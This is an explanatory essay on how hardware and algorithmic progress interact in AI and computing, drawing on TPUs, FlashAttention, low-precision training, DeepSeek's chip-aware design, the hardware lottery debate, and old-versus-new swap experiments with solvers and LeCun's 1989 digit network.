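LeCun's experience also counts against a simple hardware explanation. In the early 1990s his group at Bell Labs had ANNA, a chip that ran convolutional networks about 500 times as fast as the best workstations. It came close to commercial use in reading cheques and envelopes, but the company chose software on more ordinary chips. LeCun blames such failures partly on a lack of flexibility. ANNA also sped up running networks rather than training them, and training was the bottleneck for new research.

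Schmidhuber disagrees about the methods, arguing in *2011*, an essay from 2021, that rectified units and dropout helped but were "not really required", and that the important task was to speed up known techniques with GPUs. DanNet is good evidence for this, since it won its four contests without either. But none of those contests was ImageNet, where AlexNet overfit substantially without dropout. With more GPU time, DanNet might have avoided this problem another way. Sutskever took a similar view of hardware, telling Communications of the ACM that researchers had discussed the core ideas for many years and that the general-purpose GPU was "a key enabler of their success".

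Li says that AlexNet brought together neural networks, big data and GPU computing. In a 2017 reprint of its paper, Hinton's team wrote that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation", but called Li's dataset the "essential missing ingredient".

These people were describing their own careers, and Schmidhuber is also arguing about who deserves credit. The Toronto team's tribute to ImageNet is somewhat more credible because it credits someone else with the decisive role. The disagreement is still narrower than it looks, since none of them thinks the algorithms of 1990 were hopeless and all of them thought much more computing power was needed.

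### How far a case history can go

A single case can show what was possible, and so refute a claim that some ingredient was indispensable. Google's cluster showed that large networks could learn without GPUs, and the digit results of 2010 showed that an old algorithm could beat newer ones once it had enough speed and distorted training examples.

The evidence is much less useful for separating the contributions of hardware and software. Of the four combinations in the two-by-two test, the 2012 contest usefully covers only new methods on new hardware. The older classifiers that came second differed from AlexNet in almost everything, and there is no result for a 1990s network trained on ImageNet with two GTX 580s and the same careful tuning. The reported speed-ups, from about 3 to 150 times, don't settle the question either. They compare different cards with different processors, and the experiments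 of 2005 and 2006 show that a better program for the ordinary processor can remove much of the apparent advantage.

People also write mainly about the cases that succeeded. ANNA is known largely because one of its users later became famous for something else, and other good pairings of chip and algorithm may have failed for lack of a dataset. If Li had given up in 2007, when her mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far", GPUs would have been just as fast in 2012, but the same networks might have looked like a specialist's tool for reading digits and traffic signs.

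## Models and chips shaped to fit each other

AlexNet was trained on cards that Nvidia had designed for video games. Within a few years companies were building chips specifically for neural networks, and researchers were changing their networks and programs to suit the chips. Engineers can measure parts of this process directly, often by running the same calculation in two ways on one chip.

### How Google's TPU multiplies matrices

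Google had considered special chips since 2006, but its data centres had enough spare capacity to run the few suitable programs almost for free. In 2013 its engineers projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres to run the speech recognition networks. Google then designed and deployed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months, as Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) explain in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*.

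The main part of the chip is a 256-by-256 grid of 65,536 small units, each holding one weight. In every clock cycle, a unit multiplies its weight by an input, adds the product to a sum from the unit above, and passes the new sum to the unit below and the input to the unit on its right. Engineers call this a systolic array because data pulse through it at regular intervals.

A grid of four units can illustrate the process. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 4, the left column holds the weights 2 and −1, and the right column holds the weights 3 and 5.

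1. In the first cycle, the top-left unit multiplies 3 by 2, sends the 6 down and passes the 3 to the right.
2. In the second cycle, the bottom-left unit multiplies 4 by −1 and adds the 6, which gives the first output, 2. Meanwhile the top-right unit multiplies 3 by 3 and sends the 9 down.
3. In the third cycle, the bottom-right unit multiplies 4 by 5 and adds the 9, which gives the second output, 29.

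The top-left unit can start on another example in the second cycle, so the grid works best on large batches. According to *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018), an N-by-N grid takes 2N + B cycles to process B inputs. On the TPU's grid, a single input would take 513 cycles, and a thousand would take 1,512 cycles, or about 1.5 each.

Reading a large memory uses much more power than arithmetic does, so the grid saves power by reading each input once and using it 256 times. Control circuitry takes up only 2% of the chip's area, far less than in a GPU or an ordinary processor. Nvidia's matrix units work in much the same way, although *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) describes their weights as moving through the grid instead of staying in place.

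The first TPU could run trained networks but not train them. On six Google programs, it was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as an Intel processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU from the same period. The comparison somewhat favoured the TPU. Jouppi and colleagues left out a newer Nvidia GPU because its memory lacked the error protection Google required, and they turned off the K80's faster mode because it needed more power and cooling. Both decisions make sense for a company choosing data centre equipment, but they make the figure less useful as a general comparison of the TPU and GPU designs.

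Slow memory also limited the TPU's speed. To reach its peak, a program needed about 1,350 multiplications for every byte of weights it fetched. Google's two LSTM programs performed 64 and 96, which limited them to 5–7% of the peak. The two convolutional networks performed 1,750 and 2,888, but such networks made up only 5% of the work. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that giving the TPU the K80's memory would have tripled its speed.

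Google's later TPUs can also train networks. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes five generations with the same basic layout. The last row of the table follows from the two above it.

| | TPU v2 | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2025 |
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers | 46 trillion FLOP/s | 2,307 trillion FLOP/s |
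| Memory bandwidth | 700 billion bytes/s | 7,300 billion bytes/s |
| Operations per byte needed to reach the peak | 66 | 316 |

From TPU v2 to Ironwood, arithmetic became 50 times as fast, while memory became only about 10 times as fast. A program that does just enough arithmetic per byte to keep a TPU v2 busy would leave Ironwood's arithmetic units idle about four-fifths of the time. Chip designers find it easier to add arithmetic than bandwidth, so methods that do a lot of arithmetic on little data gain more from each new chip.

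### Why the Transformer suits parallel chips

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its state, that summarises what it has read. The state after the tenth token depends on the state after the ninth, so the chip can't work on both at once. A text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in a row, and during training the program must then work back through them.

A Transformer has no such state. Each layer computes three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how relevant the second is to the first. The layer turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, then averages the values using those weights. This operation is called attention.

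During training the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can compute the queries, keys and scores for all tokens at once, in a few large matrix products. The program blanks out the scores for later tokens because otherwise the network could look up the words it is learning to predict.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the Transformer, compared attention with recurrent layers, the type used in LSTMs, by the number of operations and sequential steps each needs. For n tokens with d numbers each, a recurrent layer takes roughly n × d² operations and attention takes n² × d. With 1,000 tokens of 500 numbers each, that is about 250 million operations for the recurrent layer and 500 million for attention. However, the recurrent layer needs about 1,000 sequential steps, while attention needs a small, constant number regardless of the number of tokens.

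| | Operations | Steps that must happen in order |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layer | 250 million | 1,000 |
| Attention | 500 million | A small fixed number |

Attention takes twice as many operations in this example, but a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can do most of them simultaneously. An LSTM can also use those units if it processes a batch of hundreds of texts at once, but it still needs 1,000 sequential steps. Batch size is also limited, because memory runs out and, beyond some size, larger batches stop speeding up learning.

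The advantage mostly disappears when a Transformer writes text. Each new token depends on the previous one, so the model must produce them in order, and the chip must fetch the stored keys and values of all the earlier tokens for each new one. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's eighth TPU generation will have separate chips for training and for running models because the two jobs place different demands on hardware.

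Compute-equivalent gains count only operations, so the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM on real chips may have been larger than Gundlach and colleagues found.

### FlashAttention

Attention's weakness on modern chips is the size of its table of scores. With 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries, or 134 megabytes at two bytes each, and a model has many such tables. The queries, keys and values that go with each table might take up only a megabyte each.

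A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory next to its arithmetic units. An ordinary attention program writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to compute the weights, writes the weights, and reads those back to average the values. This moves over 500 megabytes for one table of scores, and the arithmetic units are idle for most of that time.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids storing the table. Its program loads a block of queries, keys and values into the fast memory, computes that block's scores, uses them immediately and throws them away. This is difficult because each weight depends on the total for its whole row, which isn't available until the program has processed every block.

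The program solves this by keeping, for each query, the largest score so far and running totals of the weights and the weighted values. When a later block contains a larger score, the program shrinks the old totals to match the new scale.

Suppose the scores are 1, 3 and 4, the values are 10, 20 and 30, and each weight is 2 to the power of the score. (Real programs use powers of e ≈ 2.718.) The ordinary method gives weights of 2, 8 and 16 and an average of 660 / 26 = 25.4. A block-by-block program might read only the first two scores to begin with. It subtracts the larger one, 3, from both, which gives weights of 1/4 and 1. The weights add up to 1.25 and the weighted values to 22.5. When the program reads the score of 4, it halves both totals because the largest score has gone up by one, then adds the new weight of 1 and the new value of 30. The average is 41.25 / 1.625 = 25.4, exactly as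 before.

Training uses the attention scores a second time, to work out how to change the network's weights. FlashAttention recomputes them from the queries and keys because that is faster than fetching a stored table.

Dao and colleagues timed FlashAttention and standard attention on an Nvidia A100, using the attention layers of GPT-2, an older language model. FlashAttention did about 13% more operations (75.2 billion versus 66.6 billion), but it moved 4.4 gigabytes of data rather than 40.3 and finished in 7.3 milliseconds rather than 41.7. Both programs compute the same function and ran on the same chip, so the nearly sixfold speed-up almost certainly came from the software.

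Later versions followed Nvidia's new chips. The table gives the best speeds that their developers reported, which most real workloads won't reach.

| Version | Chip | Trillion FLOP/s | Share of the chip's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |

The share of the peak barely changes, but keeping it steady took a lot of work. FlashAttention-2 reached only about 35% of the peak on an H100 (some 350 trillion FLOP/s) because it didn't use that chip's ability to move data and multiply matrices at the same time. On the B200, the matrix units doubled in speed but the circuits that calculate powers of e did not, so FlashAttention-4 calculates some of those powers with ordinary multiplications and additions.

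This is close to a two-by-two test. Moving the old program to the new chip gained a factor of about 1.5, and switching to the new program on that chip gained another 2.1. The fourth combination, the new program on the old chip, is missing because FlashAttention-3 relies on instructions that the A100 doesn't have. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider had warned of this problem with such experiments. Without the fourth result, the interaction can't be calculated, even though the programmers plainly wrote the new version for the new chip.

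### Training with smaller numbers

Early GPU training used 32 bits for each number. Numbers with fewer bits take less time to move and need smaller circuits. Jouppi and colleagues cite estimates that multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers.

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that sets its precision. Formats differ in how many bits they give to the exponent and the fraction.

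| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 32-bit | 8 | 23 |
| Standard 16-bit (FP16) | 5 | 10 |
| Google's 16-bit (BF16) | 8 | 7 |
| One common 8-bit format | 4 | 3 |
| One common 4-bit format | 2 | 1 |

Google designed TPU v2 on the assumption that neural networks need range more than precision. Its BF16 format covers about the same range as the 32-bit format, but has so few fraction bits that neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart. The 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

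Coarse rounding can ruin training, as Steinkraus and colleagues found in 2005 on their ATI card. If a weight is 1 and a training step adds 0.001, BF16 rounds the result back to 1, however many times the step is repeated. Programs therefore usually keep a more precise master copy of each weight and convert it to fewer bits only for the multiplications. They also add up the products in a wider format.

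FP16 has a different problem. It rounds numbers much smaller than 0.00000006 to zero, and many gradients, the values used to adjust a network's weights, are that small. In *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), Micikevicius, Narang and colleagues multiplied the loss by a constant before working backwards through the network, which made all the gradients larger by the same factor. They then divided the gradients by the constant before updating the master weights. With a constant of 1,024, a gradient of 0.00000001 becomes about 0.00001, which FP16 can store.

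At 8 and 4 bits, a single constant is not enough, so each small block of numbers usually gets its own scale. That way, one large number affects only the others in its block. To store 0.012, 0.03 and −0.06 in the 4-bit format, a program can divide them by 0.01 to get 1.2, 3 and −6, and round the first to 1. If the same block also contained the number 6, the scale would have to be 1, and the three small numbers would all round to zero.

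Nvidia's 4-bit format groups numbers into blocks of 16. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the company's researchers combined it with several other precautions. They kept some sensitive layers at higher precision and rounded at random in the backward calculations, so that 1.2 becomes 1 three times in five and 1.5 twice in five, which averages to 1.2. They trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, and it scored 62.58% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for a model trained with 8-bit numbers. One model of moderate size can't show that the method works for the largest ones, and Nvidia sells the chips that benefit, but a training run this long is better evidence than the short runs that usually accompany a new format.

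LeCun recommended 32-bit precision for research so that, when an experiment fails, researchers know that rounding wasn't the cause. Low precision suits methods whose normal behaviour people already know, but it may be another small disadvantage for unfamiliar ideas.

### Nvidia's account of its thousandfold gain

At the 2023 Hot Chips conference, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said one of the company's chips could run neural networks about 1,000 times as fast as one from ten years earlier. He divided the gain into four factors.

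| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 |

In Dally's figures, fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 20 times as much energy as a single multiplication and addition. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices spreads that energy over many operations. Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero.

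By this account, smaller transistors contributed only a factor of 2.5 to the thousandfold gain, and most of the rest came from fitting the chip to neural networks. The factor of 16 from number formats is partly software progress, because a chip that works with 8-bit numbers is useless for AI unless someone finds a way to get good answers from them.

These are a vendor's figures for peak speed. The factor of 2 for sparsity applies only if the network has been trimmed so that at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Otherwise, the gain is 500-fold, and it is even smaller for programs limited by memory access.

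### DeepSeek designs around its chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market under US export restrictions. The chip exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed of the H100. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* how the company's engineers designed the model around these limits.

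DeepSeek's V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its large layers contains many small networks, called experts, but uses only a few of them for each token. The model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them per token. By DeepSeek's count, training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all 405 billion of its weights.

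This design requires extra communication, because the experts sit on different chips and the program has to send each token to the chips that hold the eight experts it needs. Connections inside a machine were about four times as fast as those between machines. DeepSeek divided the 256 experts in a layer into eight groups, put each group on one machine, and limited each token to experts on at most four machines. The program sends a token over the slower network once per machine, then passes it on over the fast connections inside, so the token crosses the slower network at most four times instead of eight. This limit is part of the model, because it restricts which combinations of experts a token can use, but its purpose is to suit the connections between machines.

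DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in 8 bits, with a separate scale for each small block of numbers. In its tests on smaller models, this raised the loss by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. However, the H800's matrix units kept only 13 fraction bits when adding the 8-bit products, too few for long sums. The engineers had to move partial sums to the chip's ordinary 32-bit units at regular intervals, which took extra time.

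DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values that a Transformer stores while generating text. It needs about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with about 516 for Llama 3.1. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52, and the chip has to read this data again for every new token.

Zhao and colleagues end their paper with requests to chip makers, including more precise addition, built-in support for block scales, and a single network within and between machines. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already had built-in block scales, so model developers and chip makers influence each other, though Nvidia had presumably chosen that feature well before DeepSeek asked for it.

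DeepSeek has since adapted its software to Chinese chips. In October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the program it uses to run its models, for both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). In December it added the code that runs its V4.1 Flash model for customers on Huawei's Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that over two hours of operation, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token of an answer was 277 milliseconds, and the model then generated each answer at about 138 tokens a second.

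Those numbers are less impressive than they look because much of the speed came from reusing stored results, which would help on any chip. Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) adds that 97.2% of the input was already in storage from earlier requests, so an average request contained fewer than 3,000 new tokens. The figures also cover only one model on one kind of chip, so they don't show how the Ascend compares with Nvidia's hardware.

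The work shows why chips are hard to replace. Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that developers had spent years tuning the programs that run large models to CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and that adapting them to Ascend was slow and unrewarding. DeepSeek's engineers rewrote the main calculations, the memory handling and the communication between chips. They also had the ordinary processor prepare the next batch while the Ascend works on the current one. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at China's CCID institute, told Science and Technology Daily that some Chinese chip makers used to start adapting models only after finishing a chip, and that they can now learn from problems in live use before designing the next one. He added that DeepSeek had not published everything, and that other companies would still need parts of the system,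 such as the shared store of earlier results.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. In her account, neural networks were held back for decades by unsuitable hardware and succeeded once GPUs arrived. She worries that chips made for matrix multiplication now make it harder to try anything else. One of her examples is the capsule network, a design meant to track how the parts of an object fit together, which runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs.

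In an older example from LeCun, most neural networks from the 1950s to the 1980s used neurons with only two possible outputs, largely because computers multiplied so slowly. If every input is 0 or 1, a computer can use addition instead. Backpropagation needs neurons whose output changes smoothly, and these became practical only when workstations could do about a million multiplications a second. LeCun thinks this is one reason the method caught on so late. Slow hardware had led researchers to study a kind of network that backpropagation couldn't train.

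In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh and colleagues measured how hard it is to switch hardware. They ran functions from PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three popular tools for writing neural networks, on GPUs and TPUs. More than 40% of the key functions in a tool could fail when moved to another kind of chip. Of the PyTorch functions they timed, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on a TPU than on a GPU. For JAX, which Google developed with TPUs in mind, 91.8% were faster on the TPU.

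This is strong evidence that software ties researchers to particular chips, but weaker evidence about which ideas succeed. Mince and colleagues timed functions one at a time, while a real training run spends most of its time on a few well-tuned functions and so may slow down much less. Companies can also fix missing functions if enough customers ask, so the results describe the tools as they were in 2023.

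One reply to Hooker is that hardware also follows ideas that have already succeeded. Google built its first TPU because neural networks were already so good at recognising speech that it expected to need far more computing power. Two Google DeepMind engineers, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, set out both sides in a post for Computer Architecture Today. One view is that deep learning won on merit, because it kept improving as people gave it more computing power, and that concentrating on one kind of chip speeds up progress for everyone. The other is that chips suit certain algorithms, which then dominate, so engineers build even more specialised chips for them. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg lean towards the second view and want chips that are easier to program for unfamiliar methods.

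Google's engineers can't have built TPU v2 for the Transformer, because they were already well into designing the chip in May 2016, the year before the Transformer appeared. Yet 15 months after the Transformer was published, Transformers made up 21% of Google's work on TPUs, and by 2026 they made up 74% of the work on its training chips. By then, LSTMs and other recurrent networks had fallen below 0.5%, from 29% of the first TPU's work in 2016. Jouppi and colleagues present this as proof that a specialised chip can adapt to new ideas. It did adapt, but the Transformer is made almost entirely of matrix multiplication, so a chip designed in 2016 for big matrix products was bound to run it well.

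The Transformer may have succeeded partly because it suited the available hardware. It does far more of its work in parallel than an LSTM, which is an advantage only on parallel chips. But Gundlach and colleagues found that it also needs fewer operations to reach the same loss, especially at larger scales. Counting operations excludes most of the benefit of suiting the hardware, so at least some of the Transformer's lead appears to come from the design itself. The count can't exclude all of that benefit, because researchers spent years improving designs that ran fast and had much less reason to improve the others.

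Researchers sometimes revive an idea that ran poorly on existing chips by changing it to suit them. In *Mamba* (2023), Gu and Dao described a recurrent network that a GPU can train quickly. Each step multiplies the state by one number and adds another, and two such steps in a row are equivalent to a single step of the same kind. The chip can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results, and process 1,024 steps in about 10 rounds. An LSTM's steps can't be merged this way because each one puts the state through a more complicated function.

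### Fewer operations can take more time

FlashAttention does more arithmetic than the method it replaced but runs faster. Doing less arithmetic, on the other hand, doesn't always save time. If a programmer sets 90% of a network's weights to zero at scattered positions, nine-tenths of the multiplications become unnecessary, but a plain systolic grid does them anyway. Google left support for such networks out of the first TPU to save development time. Nvidia's chips can skip zeros only when they follow a regular pattern of two in every four weights.

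The time spent moving data has also limited the use of faster ways to multiply matrices. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to divide each matrix into four blocks and multiply them with seven block products instead of eight. Applied repeatedly, this reduces the count to about n^2.81. But each step takes 18 block additions instead of 4, and additions move a lot of data for little arithmetic. On a chip that multiplies faster than it can fetch data from memory, the extra additions can take more time than the method saves on multiplication.

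In autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, far below the previous record of about 2.37. The October result showed that this exponent could be reached but gave no explicit algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) provided one later that month. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that an enormous constant factor in its operation count makes it useful only for impractically large matrices.

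Suppose, for illustration, that the new method takes a trillion times n^2.25 operations. It would need fewer operations than the ordinary method only when n^0.75 exceeded a trillion, which means n above 10¹⁶. A matrix of that size would have 10³² entries. The largest matrices in language models have sides in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

Neither Pass nor Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, finds a practical use for the discovery, and Maier writes that it "would not change practical computing". The November proof shows that multiplying n-by-n matrices takes at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions at every size. For matrices with sides of 16,384, that minimum is about 1/2,900 of the number the ordinary method uses. The theorem doesn't rule out a practical method that uses fewer operations than the ordinary one, but nobody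 has one that comes close to the minimum, and such a method would also have to move its data efficiently.

### Reading vendors' benchmarks

A speed test on a single chip is better controlled than anything in the historical record, because engineers can change one routine, leave everything else alone and repeat the measurement as often as they like. They can also check the cause of a change in speed, as Dao and colleagues did by counting the bytes their program moved. Dao's group published its code, so anyone with the right GPU can repeat the test.

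Comparisons between chips can mislead much more easily, even when the figures are correct. Google's claim of a 100-fold increase in peak speed from TPU v2 to Ironwood compares 16-bit arithmetic on the older chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the newer one. With 16 bits on both chips, the increase is 50-fold. The larger figure is fair for a network that trains well in 8 bits, but the smaller one is probably a better measure of hardware improvement, because the remaining factor of 2 also depended on people learning to train with less precision.

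Companies seldom publish their failures, so the benchmarks, like the case histories, overrepresent successes. No company has spent ten years tuning chips and software for LSTMs or capsule networks, as a fair test of the hardware lottery would require.

Speed is also a poor measure of capability. Computer Architecture Today cites a finding that doubling training compute lowers a language model's loss by only around 5%. An engineering team could make training twice as fast and get a model that most users couldn't tell from the old one. Speed gains become important when they accumulate over many years or make it practical to try something nobody could before. A benchmark of one routine on one chip can't measure either effect.

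## Experiments that swap old and new programs and machines

FlashAttention's timings left one cell of the two-by-two table empty because the newest program would not run on the older chip. A few researchers have tried to fill the whole table over much longer periods. They found programs and computers about twenty years old, then ran the old programs on modern computers and modern programs on the old ones. This is the most direct test of an interaction because nobody has to guess from history what an old program would have done on a better machine.

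### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets every condition on a list. For example, the conditions "A or B", "not A or C" and "not B or not C" all hold if A and C are true and B is false. Solvers try values and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. Since the late 1990s, most have also identified which choices caused the contradiction and added a condition that rules out that combination of choices.

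Fichte and colleagues ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 467-megahertz Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon computer from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number solved.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
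| **Average of the old solvers** | **52.7** | **80** |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Average of the new solvers** | **93.7** | **191** |

On average, the new computer alone adds 27 solved problems and the new solvers alone add 41, but changing both adds 138, about twice the sum of 68. The old solvers on the old computer solve an average of 52.7 problems. The new computer multiplies that score by 1.52, and the new solvers multiply it by 1.78. If the two effects were independent multipliers, the new solvers on the new computer would solve about 142 problems (52.7 × 1.52 × 1.78), but they solve 191.

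Fichte and colleagues asked instead whether software or hardware had mattered more. They compared new solvers on the old computer with old solvers on the new one, and concluded that software had mattered at least as much as hardware. Measuring the interaction also requires the results for new solvers on the new computer, which they used only as a baseline.

Individual solvers varied widely around the averages. Grasp gained almost nothing from twenty years of hardware progress, while siege solved two and a half times as many problems. For siege and MapleSat alone, the product predicts 194 solved problems and the actual result was 195, so by that standard there was practically no interaction. For siege and Glucose, the product is 266, which is impossible with 200 problems. The actual result was higher than the sum for all nine possible pairs, but higher than the product for only seven.

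The ceiling of 200 problems limits how well the new solvers can do on the new computer, which hides part of any interaction. The choice of problems probably makes any interaction look larger. Fichte and colleagues rejected one collection because Glucose solved nearly all of it within a second, and some recent competition problems because they were too big for the old computer. In a trial run on modern hardware, Glucose solved 189 of the 200 problems they chose, so the new solvers were bound to score close to 200 on the new computer. Other researchers had also used this collection to tune solvers.

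The number of problems solved in 900 seconds is also not a measure of effective compute. If many problems need slightly more than 900 seconds, two independent speed-ups can raise the count by more than the product of their separate gains. The problems were sampled so that their difficulty would roughly follow a bell curve, which allows a crude correction. Suppose the logarithm of the solving time follows such a curve, and the better computer and the better solvers each speed up every problem by a fixed factor. The other three averages then predict about 124 solved problems for new solvers on the new computer, still far below the observed 191. The correction doesn't account for different solvers finding different problems hard, but the gap is large enough that a real interaction seems likely.

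Some of the interaction between hardware and software may come from tuning. MapleSat won the 2019 competition and did best on the new computer, but it was the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation but suspected that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

Tuning can't fully explain the pattern, because a similar one appears in programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote solvers of several generations in one uniform style without hardware tricks. He also wrote a preprocessor, which simplifies a problem before the search begins. Adding it to his simplest solver changed the score from 6 to 4 on the old computer and from 4 to 45 on the new one. Such small counts are unreliable, and the plain solver oddly did slightly worse on the faster computer, but a rise to 45 is hard to dismiss. The preprocessor may have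 used up too much of the 900 seconds on the slow machine.

In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues ran solvers from the last 30 years on the same hardware and found a "remarkable improvement". This is good evidence of software progress, but the experiment did not vary the hardware.

### The 1989 digit network

In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images, each 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun 4/260, the workstation that outran the Symbolics 3600 on Gabriel's tests. Their simulator was written in Lisp.

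The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network in 2022 and trained it on a MacBook Air laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast as the original. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank similar ones from MNIST, and he had to guess some details of the design. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. He then added modern methods one at a time, keeping the earlier changes in place.

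| Change | Passes through the training images | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (1989 methods) | 23 | 82 |
| Modern measure of error | 23 | 87 |
| Modern rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to a pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 |

Together the changes removed about 60% of the errors and made training take almost four times as long. On the Sun, that would have meant nearly twelve days instead of three, which is slow but feasible, so the better methods did not need a better computer. The better computer did little for the old methods except save time. Karpathy found that training the original network for longer brought no substantial improvement. For a network of this size, the evidence suggests a large software gain and hardly any interaction between hardware and software.

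Karpathy ran out of easy improvements at about 30 errors. He tried a miniature Transformer for images, with about as many weights and operations as the old network, and it did worse. Several other inventions of the past 33 years mainly help keep training stable in much larger networks, so they were of no use here. He concluded that further progress would probably have required a larger network, and that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer.

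More data would have helped too. With 50,000 training images, the network made 54 errors using the 1989 methods and 24 using the modern ones. Karpathy pointed out that extra data slows down training but not the finished network. Training with the 1989 methods went through the larger set 100 times, which was about 30 times as much work as the original run and would have taken about three months on the Sun.

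Karpathy also tried an A100, a GPU built for data centres. It was slower than the laptop, most likely because the network is tiny and the program adjusts its weights after every image. At peak speed, an A100 could do the about 400,000 operations for one image in roughly a billionth of a second. But starting each small calculation takes far longer than that, and the program can't begin the next image until it has updated the weights. Karpathy thought a GPU could make training another 100 times faster if it processed all the images as one batch. But that changes the training method to suit the machine, so it no longer counts as running the old program on new hardware.

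### Optimisation solvers

Companies use linear programs to find the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints. In a mixed-integer program, some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares the fastest commercial solver on each problem from the start of that period with the fastest from the end.

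Koch and colleagues measured the hardware gain by timing old code on an 870-megahertz Pentium III and on a modern Intel processor. According to their slides, the average time in one test, on routines that had hardly changed in twenty years, fell from 1,146 seconds to 56, a factor of about 20. On the modern processor, the new solvers were 9 times as fast as the old ones on linear programs and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer programs, so the total gains from hardware and software were about 180 and 1,000.

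Multiplying the two factors gives the joint gain even if hardware and software interact, because the first factor compares the old and new computers running old solvers, and the second compares old and new solvers on the new computer. To measure the interaction, Koch and colleagues would have needed to run the new solvers on the Pentium III, but no current version works on such an old machine. They also measured the hardware factor on problems other than the mixed-integer ones.

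Koch and colleagues did give a reason to expect hardware and software to help each other less than they used to. A solver first ignores the whole-number rule. If the best plan calls for 2.5 trucks, it creates one subproblem with at most 2 trucks and another with at least 3, and keeps splitting until it has the answer. Most new methods reduce the number of subproblems. One problem took an old solver on the old computer 28,354 subproblems and 32 hours, while a new solver on the new computer needed one subproblem and less than 3 seconds. Recent processors have improved mostly by adding cores, which can work on separate subproblems at the same time, but extra cores help little when there is only one subproblem. Koch and colleagues call hardware and algorithms "non-synergistic" to some extent, and add that this was different in the past.

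The factor of 50 covers only problems that both generations of solvers could finish. In the main collection of 240 mixed-integer problems, the old solvers failed on 149 even with a day on the modern processor. The new solvers finished those in 104 seconds on average. The speed-up for the whole collection therefore depends heavily on how failures are counted. If each failure is counted as taking the full time limit, the new solvers are 37 times as fast with a limit of one hour and 335 times as fast with a limit of 24 hours. Koch and colleagues could raise the figure above 8,000 by setting a large enough penalty for failures.

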